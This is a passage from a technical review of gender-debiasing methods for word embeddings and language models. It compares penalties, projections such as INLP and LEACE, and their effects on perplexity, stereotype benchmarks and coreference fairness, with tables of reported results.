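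The edit also reduced bias in the model's behaviour. Van der Wal and colleagues took the model's final hidden state for sentences such as "A janitor is playing the guitar" and compared it with the final states for the same sentence about a man and about a woman. They measured bias by which of the two it was more similar to. The average bias over 54 occupations fell substantially within three deletions. The model uses the same embedding table for input and output, so the edit presumably also changed how it scored candidate words.

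Three deletions were enough because training had concentrated gender information in a small part of the embedding. Male and female words could be told apart with about 90 percent accuracy from a single coordinate, compared with about 93 percent from the whole vector. This concentration took time to develop. When van der Wal and colleagues made the same deletions after only one pass through the training text, they removed much less bias. So this kind of edit worked better on a more thoroughly trained model, which is the opposite of what the WikiText-2 result would suggest.

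Edits deeper in the model can be even more selective. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) looked for the smallest set of hidden units that would make a trained LSTM switch its preferred pronoun for a person with a given occupation, while penalising changes to its other predictions. Changing an average of 5.7 of the 1,300 units, at a single word, switched the pronoun in 95.8 percent of cases. The divergence between the old and new predictions was 0.009, where 0 means identical. This shows that a small, targeted change to a trained model can switch a gender preference with little effect on its other predictions. However, it isn't debiasing, since it replaces one gender preference with another, and it doesn't change the embeddings.

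*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) compared several ways of choosing which parts of a model to switch off. Depending on the method, the perplexity of the model's output ranged from 0.4 percent lower to 30 percent higher. A second model, GPT-2 Large, calculated those perplexities from lists of labels, so they mostly reflect how tidy the output was and can't be compared directly with the LSTM figures. Still, the range is wide for edits made at the same stage.

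### A penalty during training

If the trouble with a late edit is that the other layers can't adjust, the natural alternative is to push gender out of the embeddings while the whole model is still learning. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, did this with a three-layer LSTM. At every training step, they recalculated the gender directions, keeping enough of them to account for half of the variation among the gendered pairs. They then added a term to the training loss:

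loss = prediction loss + λ ‖NB‖²

N holds the vectors of the words that should be neutral, and B holds the gender directions, so the extra term is the sum of the squared gender components of the neutral words. λ sets how much weight this term gets relative to predicting the text.

To measure bias, they had each model write about a million tokens and counted which words turned up within ten words of a male or a female term. The bias of a word w is

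bias(w) = log( P(w | female) / P(w | male) )

where the probabilities are corrected for how common male and female terms are. The table gives the average size of this bias, ignoring its sign, for models trained on Penn Treebank (mostly news articles), WikiText-2 and a sample of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

| Penalty strength λ | Penn Treebank: perplexity | Bias | WikiText-2: perplexity | Bias | CNN/Daily Mail: perplexity | Bias |
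|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.56 | 0.74 | 67.67 | 0.70 | 118.01 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 62.83 | 0.63 | 67.78 | 0.61 | | |
| 0.1 | 62.48 | 0.64 | 67.89 | 0.65 | 116.49 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 62.50 | 0.70 | 69.07 | 0.70 | 116.19 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 63.36 | 0.76 | 69.36 | 0.65 | 121.00 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 62.63 | 0.84 | 69.56 | 0.74 | 120.55 | 0.62 |

A mild penalty barely affected the language model's quality. On WikiText-2, a λ of 0.01 cut the average bias by 13 percent and raised the loss by less than 0.002 nats per token. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, a λ of 0.5 cut the bias by a third, and perplexity fell slightly. Even the strongest penalty raised the loss on WikiText-2 by only 0.028 nats, about a hundredth of the increase in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

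With a strong penalty (λ = 1), average bias was higher than with no penalty on all three corpora. Perplexity was also worse. Bordia and Bowman attribute the rise in both to the model becoming unstable. Milder penalties reduced bias with little or no increase in perplexity. These results don't look much like the trade-off between perplexity and bias that Bordia and Bowman describe. They reason that a model which gives male and female words equal probability must predict real text less well.

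They prefer another measure, the slope of the line relating each word's bias in the generated text to its bias in the training text. A slope of 0.4 means that each additional point of bias in the training text is associated with 0.4 more points in the generated text. At the best penalty strength, the slope fell from 0.40 to 0.31 on Penn Treebank, from 0.29 to 0.20 on WikiText-2 and from 0.22 to 0.14 on the news articles. At a penalty strength (λ) of 1, it was within 0.02 of its original value on every corpus.

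A second way of counting casts doubt on these improvements. Instead of stopping at ten words, it included words at any distance, with less weight the further away they were. By that count, average bias on the news articles rose from 0.43 to 0.85 at a λ of 0.1, and on Penn Treebank it rose at every penalty strength. The penalty consistently helped only on WikiText-2. The scores for individual words are also erratic. In the WikiText-2 models, the score for "manager" was −1.60 with no penalty (a strong male association), −0.04 at a λ of 0.01, −1.08 at 0.5 and −0.30 at 0.8. Bordia and Bowman report one result per setting, so it is hard to separate small effects from chance.

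The penalty depends on both the length and the direction of the vectors, so training can reduce it by shortening the vectors of neutral words without making gender a smaller share of them. It also covers only the directions that explain half the variation among the pairs, so any gender information in the other directions is not penalized.

The results in the table come from models with the penalty on the input embeddings alone, so the output embeddings could still encode gender. Bordia and Bowman also penalised both sets at once. They report that perplexity then rose much more than when they penalised either set alone, but they give no figures. A plausible reason is that a model can use unpenalised output embeddings to compensate for what it loses at the input. When both sets are penalised, it has fewer ways to predict words like "pregnant" or "beard", whose probability should depend on who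 the sentence is about.

### The same penalty, tested on occupations

Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, repeated Bordia and Bowman's method on about 8 million tokens of Daily Mail articles, choosing the penalty strength that worked best. They compared it with word swapping and with a penalty of their own, which ignores the embeddings and looks at the model's predictions. For each gendered pair, such as "he" and "she", it penalises any difference in probability between the two words:

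penalty = λ × average over pairs of | log( P(female word) / P(male word) ) |

They measured bias in generated text, as Bordia and Bowman had. They also measured occupation bias, or how unequal the probabilities of gendered words are after a prompt such as "The doctor is a".

| Treatment | Perplexity | Bias in generated text | Same, corrected for the number of male and female words | Occupation bias | Bias in embeddings |
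|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 117.8 | 0.531 | 0.282 | 1.447 | 0.528 |
| Penalty on embeddings | 114.4 | 0.381 | 0.329 | 1.861 | 0.373 |
| Word swapping | 118.0 | 0.208 | 0.149 | 0.703 | 0.268 |
| Penalty on predictions (λ = 1) | 121.0 | 0.218 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

The penalty on embeddings again did no harm to perplexity, and even improved it. Qian and colleagues suggest that it has a slight regularising effect, which stops the model from fitting the training text too closely. But it made occupation bias 29 percent worse. The text generated by this model was more biased once the measure corrected for how often men and women were mentioned. Without that correction, the text looked less biased, probably because it mentioned men and women about equally often, while the untreated model used 1.4 male words for every female one.

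Penalising the predictions removed almost all of the occupation bias, and it also removed 99 percent of the bias in the embeddings, even though the penalty didn't apply to them directly. But removing some bias from the embeddings made the occupation predictions worse. This is good evidence that what a language model has to predict shapes its embeddings, and that editing them is an indirect way to change its predictions.

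The penalty on predictions pushes "his" and "her" towards equal probability everywhere, even after "The queen took off", where a competent model should prefer "her". Part of the 0.026 nats it added to the loss therefore probably reflects a real decline in quality. Qian and colleagues wanted to develop a version that accounts for context.

### Starting from debiased vectors

In *Impact of Gender Debiased Word Embeddings in Language Modeling*, Basta and Costa-jussà (2021) trained word2vec on WikiText-103, a collection of about 103 million tokens from Wikipedia, and debiased the vectors with Bolukbasi and colleagues' code. They then trained three LSTM language models, one with the original vectors, one with the debiased vectors and one that learned its vectors from scratch.

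They measured the models' perplexity on short sentences about occupations and on GAP, Google's set of passages balanced between men and women.

| Test text | Original word2vec | Debiased word2vec | Learned with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He is a father" and similar | 345.7 | 331.9 | 204.7 |
| "She is a mother" and similar | 524.6 | 499.1 | 238.8 |
| "He is a" + stereotypically male occupation | 402.3 | 377.8 | 247.3 |
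| "She is a" + the same occupations | 515.1 | 481.3 | 307.6 |
| "She is a" + stereotypically female occupation | 598.0 | 566.5 | 311.8 |
| "He is a" + the same occupations | 469.8 | 447.2 | 282.6 |
| Balanced passages (GAP) | 1,343.7 | 1,343.6 | 340.5 |

Debiasing made no difference to perplexity on the balanced passages and lowered it by 4 to 7 percent on the short sentences. Basta and Costa-jussà interpret the lower figures as a sign that stereotypes were neutralised, but perplexity also fell for sentences that follow the stereotype. The perplexity of "he is an archaeologist" fell from 740.0 to 687.7, and that of "she is an archaeologist" fell from 937.9 to 878.6. A general drop looks more like a change in the scale of the vectors, or a difference between two training runs, than the removal of a stereotype.

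The edit did not remove much bias either. Replacing "he" with "she" in the sentences about stereotypically male occupations raised perplexity by 28.0 percent with the original vectors and by 27.4 percent with the debiased ones.

Whether a model used word2vec vectors or learned its own mattered far more than debiasing. On the balanced passages, the model that learned its own vectors did better by 1.37 nats per token. The exact figure may be unreliable because nearly half of the distinct words in those passages were missing from the models' vocabulary, but the same model also did much better on every other test.

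Basta and Costa-jussà conclude that this model was also the least biased. That holds for the general preference for "he", which was weaker in this model, but not for stereotypes about occupations. With the original word2vec vectors, the penalty for "she" was about the same with stereotypically female occupations (27.3 percent) as with male ones (28.0 percent), so that model seems to have preferred "he" regardless of the job. The model that learned its own vectors distinguished much more clearly between men's and women's jobs, with a penalty of 24.4 percent for male occupations and only 10.3 percent for female ones. Perhaps it was good enough at its task to pick up the stereotype.

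### Adjusting to the edit, and relearning the bias

In these experiments, the timing of the edit mattered more than the edit itself. Lu and colleagues applied the 2016 method after training, and loss rose by 2.60 nats per token. Basta and Costa-jussà applied the same method before training and found no increase. The comparison is not clean, because the experiments also differ in corpus, model size and test text, among other things. But a mismatch between the edited embeddings and the later layers would explain the difference, and it is consistent with the small increases in loss from penalties applied during training.

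The results of van der Wal and colleagues indicate, however, that a late edit doesn't necessarily wreck the model. It has to be small and leave intact whatever else the later layers depend on, because those layers can no longer adapt. Early edits require less care.

Further training can undo the debiasing of word embeddings, since stereotypes help a model predict text that contains them. Lu and colleagues found that occupation bias grew during training as the loss fell. Adding sentences with swapped words limited that growth, because the stereotype no longer helped the model predict its training text. The bias came back in one of their pronoun-resolution models, which started from debiased vectors and trained them further.

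That probably explains why the early edits achieved so little. Basta and Costa-jussà's debiased vectors barely changed the gap between "he" and "she", and in Qian and colleagues' test, the penalty on embeddings worsened occupation bias. Van der Wal and colleagues' late edit did better because no further training followed it.

A current chat model can go through a lot more training after its embeddings are debiased. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked successive versions of OLMo 3, a fully open family of language models, to write about invented people with a given occupation and education. When the prompt left gender open, each stage of training after the base model further raised the odds that the person would be a woman. The models overrepresented women relative to the American workforce, except in occupations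 that men heavily dominate. This bias differs from the one in the 2018 models, so editing the base model's embeddings to counter the old stereotype would not have targeted it.

There are other reasons not to apply these numbers to newer systems. The recurrent models were tiny by today's standards, and none was trained on more than about 103 million tokens. Most of the bias tests used short template sentences such as "He is a surgeon", which are not much like the text people ask a model to write. Every method also depended on pairs of male and female words, which leaves out people who are neither. Qian and colleagues point out that this approach handles words such as "pregnant" badly because they have no counterpart.

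Gender bias may also be unusually easy to remove. In van der Wal and colleagues' model, common words picked up gender associations sooner than rare ones. "Nurse", which appeared 783 times in the training text, became female-biased earlier than "receptionist", which appeared 66 times. Van der Wal and colleagues expect that large models are trained on enough gendered words to concentrate gender in a few places, where a late edit can remove it with little damage. Words for smaller social groups are much rarer, so associations with those groups may still be spread across the embedding even in a large model, and deleting them could remove less bias and do more damage.

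## Do the same costs appear in transformer models?

The same costs appear in transformers, the design behind today's language models, but they vary widely between models. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) found that one method doubled the perplexity of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, but barely changed the perplexity of Google's BERT. In models from 2023 and 2024, similar edits have usually done less damage, but several also removed little bias.

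### Editing a vector that depends on its sentence

Like the LSTMs, a transformer starts from a table with one vector per token. Each layer then updates every token's vector with information from other tokens in the text. After a few layers, "nurse" has different vectors in "he works as a nurse" and "she works as a nurse". Editing the table removes only the gender information in the word's initial vector, and the layers can add gender back from the context or from associations stored in their own weights. Researchers have therefore mostly edited the vectors that the layers produce while the model is running.

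Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, adapted hard debiasing to sentence representations. They chose to edit the representations because retraining a model like BERT took hundreds of machines several weeks. Their method, SentenceDebias, starts from word pairs such as man–woman, or triples such as Judaism–Christianity–Islam. It finds sentences containing these words in Wikipedia articles, film reviews, Reddit posts, television dialogue and spoken reviews. It then swaps the word to make a matching sentence, for example by changing "his fans" to "her fans".

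The model turns each sentence into a vector. Principal component analysis, which also produced the 2016 gender direction, then finds the k directions v₁ to v_k that best capture the differences, and the method subtracts them from every new sentence vector h:

h′ = h − Σ (h·v_j) v_j

The method has to centre the vectors before this analysis, and Liang and colleagues' text and pseudocode differ on how. Centring each matched pair on its own average, as in 2016, keeps the difference between "his" and "her". The text describes centring all the male sentences on the male average and all the female ones on the female average, which would subtract much of the difference the method is meant to find.

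SentenceDebias leaves out the equalising step because it is impossible to list every sentence containing "man" along with its counterpart. On a sentence version of WEAT that compares male and female names with career and family words, the method moved BERT's effect size from 0.477 to −0.096. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, had a similar effect by itself. After fine-tuning on film reviews, BERT's effect size was 0.036, and SentenceDebias then moved it to −0.109.

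### Learning what to delete

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of Ravfogel and colleagues, needs labelled examples instead of matched pairs. For gender, Meade and colleagues labelled Wikipedia sentences by whether they contained a male word, a female word or neither. In the simplest case, with two labels, each linear classifier that INLP trains has one weight vector w, and INLP removes the part of each sentence vector x that lies along it:

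x′ = x − (w·x) w / ‖w‖²

The classifier's score, w·x′, is now zero for every sentence, and INLP repeats the process until no linear classifier does better than guessing. In a system that classifies documents, Ravfogel and colleagues then retrain the final layer so it can adjust to the edit, but a language model usually keeps its old final layer.

INLP can delete far more than it needs to, as Haghighatkhah and colleagues showed on static embeddings. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) ran 20 rounds of INLP on BERT to remove part of speech (noun, verb and so on). This deleted 360 of the vector's 768 dimensions, yet a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than chance. Their own method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), needed to delete only 17 dimensions to remove part of speech.

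LEACE relies on a theorem that a linear classifier can do no better than giving everyone the same answer if and only if every group has the same average vector. The "if" direction follows because the usual loss functions are convex, so a linear classifier's average loss on a group is at least as large as its loss on that group's average vector. When all the groups share one average vector, a constant answer therefore does at least as well as any linear classifier.

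Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that moves the vectors least, in mean squared distance. For two groups, its formula reduces to

x′ = x − δ · (δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)) / (δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

where δ is the difference between the two group averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together.

For example, suppose a vector has two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8. Men and women differ on average only in the first coordinate. An ordinary projection sets that coordinate to zero, which gives a mean squared change of 1. LEACE replaces it with its best linear prediction from the second coordinate, which is 0.8 times the second coordinate. This gives a mean squared change of 0.36. Both methods make the group averages equal.

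Belrose and colleagues also measured how LEACE affects a language model's loss, but they removed information about part of speech, not gender. They applied it at every layer, starting from the first, because an edit to one layer changes the input to the next. The loss of LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta, rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69, while SAL, a cruder method that ignores correlations between coordinates, raised it to 3.24. Damage therefore depends much more on which information an edit removes, and how, than on the number of directions. A model can hardly predict text without distinguishing nouns from verbs, so these results are a poor guide to how much removing gender would raise the loss.

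When LEACE was used to remove gender information from BERT vectors of short biographies, the accuracy of a classifier that predicts professions fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The typical gap in how often it recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the edited vectors raised accuracy to 78.1 percent but also widened the gap to 0.158.

### Five methods on four models

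Meade and colleagues tested SentenceDebias, INLP and three methods that don't edit vectors directly. For word swapping, or counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), they trained the models further on altered Wikipedia text. For dropout, they also trained the models further, randomly switching off parts of the network at a higher rate than usual. Self-Debias uses a prompt to identify words a biased text would contain and makes them less likely in the output.

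They applied these methods to BERT, two of its variants (ALBERT and RoBERTa) and the small version of GPT-2, and used three tests of bias. SEAT is WEAT with the words placed in simple sentences such as "this is a nurse". CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences that differ in a few words, such as "people who live in trailers are alcoholics" and the same claim about mansions. StereoSet offers three ways to complete a sentence. After "our housekeeper is", for example, "Mexican" follows a stereotype, "American" goes against it and "computer" makes no sense. For CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, the stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model prefers the stereotype, and a score of 50 counts as unbiased.

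The table gives the results for gender, with stereotype scores from StereoSet. BERT fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, so it has no ordinary perplexity. The table instead gives its pseudo-perplexity, which is calculated by hiding each token in turn and isn't comparable with GPT-2's perplexity. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which the models were fine-tuned after debiasing.

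| Treatment | GPT-2: perplexity | Stereotype score | GLUE | BERT: pseudo-perplexity | Stereotype score | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 62.65 | 73.01 | 4.47 | 60.28 | 77.74 |
| SentenceDebias | 65.5 | 56.05 | 72.63 | 4.48 | 59.37 | 77.81 |
| INLP | 42.5 | 60.17 | 73.06 | 6.15 | 57.25 | 76.76 |
| Dropout | 37.4 | 63.35 | 73.16 | 4.20 | 60.66 | 76.28 |
| CDA | 35.3 | 64.02 | 74.21 | 4.10 | 59.61 | 77.52 |
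| Self-Debias | 31.9 | 60.84 | | 5.49 | 59.34 | |

SentenceDebias raised GPT-2's loss by 0.78 nats per token, so on geometric average the model gave the correct next token less than half its earlier probability. This damage is serious, but much less than the 2.60 nats in Lu and colleagues' LSTM. The same method had almost no effect on BERT, good or bad. One possible reason for the difference is that SentenceDebias subtracts everything along the deleted directions, including any part that is the same in every sentence. If that constant part is large in GPT-2, the final layer loses something it relied on. LEACE avoids this by leaving the overall average unchanged.

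Meade and colleagues suggest that BERT improved under CDA and dropout because of the extra training on Wikipedia, which is also the source of the test text, WikiText-2. But GPT-2 also had extra Wikipedia training, and it got worse. CDA's word swaps are probably not the main reason, since perplexity rose even more under dropout, which left the text unchanged.

The bias results are also inconsistent. On SEAT, INLP cut BERT's average effect size for gender from 0.620 to 0.204, while CDA raised it to 0.722. The original GPT-2 showed no significant gender bias on SEAT, so the test could hardly show an improvement, and CDA raised the average from 0.113 to 0.480. Race and religion were harder to debias for than gender. INLP made BERT's racial bias on CrowS-Pairs worse, raising the score from 62.33 to 67.96. SentenceDebias moved GPT-2's religion score from 62.86 to 35.24, which is further from the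 unbiased score of 50, in the opposite direction. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 items on religion, so this change amounts to a net 29 answers.

Self-Debias improved the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores most consistently, and Meade and colleagues judged it the strongest method. It changes the model's output rather than its vectors, so they couldn't test it on SEAT or GLUE.

GLUE scores hardly changed. GPT-2 with SentenceDebias lost 0.38 points, even though its perplexity had doubled. Meade and colleagues attribute this to the edits leaving enough of the representation intact, and to fine-tuning, which lets the model relearn whatever else the task needs. This is plausible, but relearning can also bring back a stereotype, as it did when Belrose and colleagues refitted their classifier.

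### Why random guessing gets a perfect bias score

Meade and colleagues show that a debiased model can improve its stereotype score just by getting worse at language. Their example is a model that chooses between "Mexican" and "American" at random. It is useless as a language model, but it has a perfect expected stereotype score of 50 because it picks the stereotype half the time.

StereoSet has a safeguard against this. Its language-modelling (LM) score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model prefers a meaningful word to the senseless one, and random guessing would score 50 here too. A combined score, icat, then rewards models that do well on both:

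icat = LM score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

A perfect model scores 100 on icat and a random one scores 50. Researchers still use the metric on newer models, as in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), which tests Llama 3.1 and 3.2.

The safeguard is too weak to reflect GPT-2's loss of quality. SentenceDebias doubled the model's perplexity but lowered its LM score only from 91.01 to 87.43. With the stereotype scores in the table, the combined score rises from 68 to 77, the best result of the five methods. INLP comes next with 73, although its perplexity was the second worst. These combined scores are only illustrative, because Meade and colleagues calculated the LM scores on all of StereoSet and the stereotype scores on its gender items alone.

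The LM score doesn't reflect the damage because the test is so easy. A model can give the correct next word half the probability it used to and still rank "American" above "computer". The formula for the combined score also allows a large drop in the LM score. With a stereotype score of 56.05, the LM score could have fallen to about 77 before the combined score dropped below the original model's.

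Stereotype scores have problems too. In *The Missing Minimal Pair*, Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) found that expressing the same stereotype with a different attribute can produce a logically inconsistent preference, so a single pair of sentences is often unreliable. Meade and colleagues note that such tests can show that a model is biased but not that it is unbiased. The improvements of one or two points that make up much of their table are therefore weak evidence that a method worked.

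### What the GLUE averages hide

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023) argue in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* that the reassuring GLUE averages understate the harm from debiasing, because most GLUE questions have little to do with gender. They fine-tuned BERT on nine GLUE tasks and debiased it during the fine-tuning, which also gave it less chance to relearn what debiasing had removed. They then scored the questions containing female, male and occupational words separately.

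They used CDA, dropout and context debiasing, which trains the model to make its vectors for occupations orthogonal to gender. The table shows their reported changes in points, averaged over the nine tasks.

| Method | All questions | With female words | With male words | With occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | −1.03 | −1.64 | −1.23 | −1.09 |
| Dropout | −0.33 | −0.59 | −0.52 | −0.59 |
| Context debiasing | −0.30 | −0.63 | −0.52 | −0.52 |

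Scores fell 1.6 to 2.1 times as much on items with female words as on all items. Among the larger tasks, the difference was biggest in CoLA, where models judge whether a sentence is grammatical. CDA lowered the CoLA score by 1.36 points overall and by 3.42 points on sentences with female words. In some tasks, the overall score rose while the score on items with female words fell. On QNLI, a question-answering task, context debiasing raised the overall score by 0.25 points but lowered the score on items with female words by 0.19.

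In a further experiment, Kaneko and colleagues varied the share of training examples with swapped genders from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points. On the three largest tasks, performance on gendered questions fell further as the share rose. On two of those tasks, the average over all questions only fluctuated. The researchers attribute the drop to the swaps, which can turn "she gets pregnant" into "he gets pregnant" and so remove correct information along with the stereotypes.

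Their sorting of items into groups may be unreliable, however. They count 5,371 of the 5,463 QNLI items, or 98 percent, as containing a male word, which is implausible unless the search also matched parts of words, such as the "he" in "the". The QNLI figures for context debiasing are also hard to reconcile. If the score rose by 0.25 points overall but fell by 0.06 on the "male" items, the other 92 items must have improved by about 18 points.

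Loose matching would add irrelevant questions to each group and probably make the true difference look smaller, so the argument may well still hold. The same thing happened with static embeddings, where damage to family analogies barely changed the score for the whole test. But Kaneko and colleagues tested only one version of BERT, and most of the losses they found are under two points.

### Newer models

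BERT dates from 2018 and GPT-2 from 2019, so these results may not hold for later models. In *BiasEdit*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) reran the older methods with Meade and colleagues' code on a larger GPT-2 and three models from 2024. The table shows StereoSet results for gender, with the change in LM score in brackets.

| Model | Original stereotype score | After SentenceDebias | After INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
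| GPT-2 medium | 65.58 | 67.99 (+0.29) | 63.17 (−5.15) |
| Gemma 2B | 69.25 | 68.86 (−2.65) | 52.17 (−12.50) |
| Mistral 7B | 70.19 | 68.36 (−0.61) | 69.22 (+0.35) |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.25 | 68.55 (−0.22) | 68.17 (−1.43) |

On Mistral and Llama 3, neither projection did much harm or good. SentenceDebias cut the small GPT-2's stereotype score by 6.6 points and doubled its perplexity, but it made the medium GPT-2 slightly more biased and didn't lower its LM score. A result that doesn't carry over from one size of GPT-2 to the next is a poor guide to a current chat model.

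Gemma is the exception. INLP removed most of its measured bias but also lowered its LM score by 12.5 points. Guessing at random on about 28 percent of the items would lower the LM score by the same amount, but it would reduce the stereotype score only to about 64, so random guessing can't explain all of the reduction in bias.

The prompting method, Self-Debias, did much worse on the newer models. It had barely raised the small GPT-2's perplexity, but it cut the LM scores of Gemma, Mistral and Llama 3 by 36 to 40 points on the gender items. Llama 3's score fell to 55.8, hardly better than random choice.

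LEACE has done better. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (*Dual Debiasing*, 2025) built it into the weights of 9 to 12 of the middle and upper layers of Meta's Llama models. They measured how strongly an occupation's stereotype affected the choice between "he" and "she".

In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, that effect fell by 60 percent, from 0.244 to 0.098, and perplexity barely changed (19.68 before, 19.67 after). In the 7-billion-parameter version, the effect fell by half and perplexity rose from 21.28 to 23.81, which is an increase in loss of 0.11 nats per token. Accuracy on two sets of school science questions fell by 0.4 to 1.9 points in these two models. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell by 4.1 points on one set and 0.1 on the other.

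In the larger Llama 2, perplexity was again unchanged, but the effect of factual gender, as in "king" or "waitress", fell from 0.322 to 0.159. A variant that leaves alone the directions most closely tied to factual gender kept this effect at 0.206, but left a slightly larger effect of stereotype (0.119).

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, found the same side effect when they edited only the last layer. In the original Llama 3 8B, each extra point on a scale of male stereotype multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.98. LEACE reduced this factor to 0.88, where 1 would mean no influence, but it also reduced the factor for factual gender from 19.0 to 7.7.

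Their own method, SPLICE, deletes the same direction but with a constraint that protects the correlation between the vectors and factual gender. It left the factual factor at 13.4 in Llama 3 8B. In the smaller Llama 2, it raised the factor from 15.7 to 24.3, so preserving a correlation in the vectors doesn't always preserve the model's behaviour.

Holstege and colleagues also proved that this extra care sometimes makes no difference. If someone retrains the final linear layer on the edited vectors without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), LEACE, SPLICE and SAL all lead to identical predictions. The methods delete the same information and arrange the rest differently, and the new layer can undo the arrangement. A careful edit helps mainly when the final layer stays frozen, as it usually does in a language model.

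Erasing other kinds of information can also do little harm to a model's language quality. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025), two methods of removing a concept from a DeepSeek model raised its perplexity by only 0.25 and 0.27 in one test. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) targets the embedding table to make Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 forget facts. It also tests whether the knowledge comes back after further training on a few related paragraphs. The models were better at recognising supposedly erased facts in multiple-choice questions than at producing them. A debiased model might similarly stop writing a stereotype but still favour it when choosing between given answers.

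### Removing more than a linear classifier can see

All the projections above guard against linear classifiers, but the later layers of a transformer aren't linear. Belrose and colleagues suspected that no practical method could hide a concept from every classifier without wrecking the vectors. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) come closer to doing so than that suspicion suggests. Their method trains a series of small networks to reduce any statistical dependence between a vector and gender, linear or not, while keeping the vector informative about the task.

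After the best earlier method was applied to fine-tuned BERT vectors of biographies, gender could still be predicted from them 14 points above chance. Obliviator brought this close to chance. Erasing gender reduced the accuracy of profession predictions less with vectors from Llama 3.2 and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model than with those from BERT or GPT-2. When Obliviator could use the profession labels, full erasure on DeepSeek reduced accuracy only mildly. Akbari and colleagues think that more capable models separate gender and profession better. If they are right, the loss of accuracy should keep shrinking as models improve.

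These experiments measure document classification, though, and not whether a model can still write after the edit. Researchers are also slow to move on from old models. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), which presents a newer method of the same kind, still includes BERT and GPT-2 in its tests.

Better separation can't remove the conflict altogether. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that linear erasure has a limit whenever the task and the protected attribute go together. Take biographies of nurses and surgeons, and suppose that an edit hides gender within each profession. The average nurse vector is then a for both men and women, and the average surgeon vector is b for both. If nurses make up a share p of the men and q of the women, the average man and the average woman differ by

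(p − q)(a − b)

This must be zero to hide gender in the data as a whole. If p and q differ, a must then equal b, so no linear classifier can tell nurses from surgeons. An edit that hides gender overall but keeps the professions distinguishable must therefore leave gender detectable among the nurses, the surgeons or both. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed this problem in practice in 2020, and in some experiments they trained each INLP classifier on a single profession.

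He and colleagues tested their theory on images, including chest X-rays, but the proof uses only averages, so it also applies to text. They propose a version of LEACE that hides the attribute within each group but leaves whatever can be inferred from the group itself. For biographies, this would let a reader infer that a nurse is probably a woman, but nothing more about the person's gender.

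## Do debiased embeddings make applications fairer, and at what cost in accuracy?

Debiased embeddings have made some applications fairer and left others unchanged, and in one experiment they made a classifier less fair. Accuracy has usually fallen by about two points or less, except when researchers edited the vectors of a finished system. These results depend largely on whether the system trains the vectors further, and on whether it gets its stereotypes from the vectors or from its own training data.

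### Pronoun resolution

Pronoun resolution means working out who or what a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", a system should link "he" to the physician, and should do the same when the pronoun is "she".

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a test made of 3,160 sentences of this kind, covering 40 occupations. Every sentence appears with a male and with a female pronoun. Half of the sentences, like the example above, require knowledge of the world. The other half can be resolved by grammar alone, such as "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient". A sentence is stereotypical if the pronoun refers to someone whose occupation is held mostly by people of that gender in the United States. To pass, a system must be equally accurate on stereotypical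 and anti-stereotypical sentences.

All three systems that Zhao and colleagues tested failed, scoring on average 21.1 F1 points higher on the stereotypical sentences. F1 combines the share of a system's links that are correct with the share of correct links that it finds. The systems' training text, OntoNotes, probably contributed to this gap, since over 80 percent of the people it refers to with gendered pronouns are male.

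Zhao and colleagues then retrained the best system, a neural network that uses GloVe vectors, with several changes. They changed names to codes such as "E1", replaced the GloVe vectors with ones debiased by the 2016 method, and added copies of the training text with the genders reversed.

| Changes to the system | F1 on ordinary text | Gap where world knowledge decides | Gap where grammar decides |
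|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 26.6 | 13.5 |
| Names replaced | 66.4 | 21.3 | 16.1 |
| Names replaced, debiased vectors | 66.5 | 7.9 | 0.9 |
| Names replaced, gender-swapped text | 66.2 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| All three | 66.3 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

Hard-debiased vectors cut the gap by nearly two thirds where world knowledge decides the answer and almost closed it where grammar does. They caused no loss on ordinary text, where the 1.3-point drop came from replacing the names.

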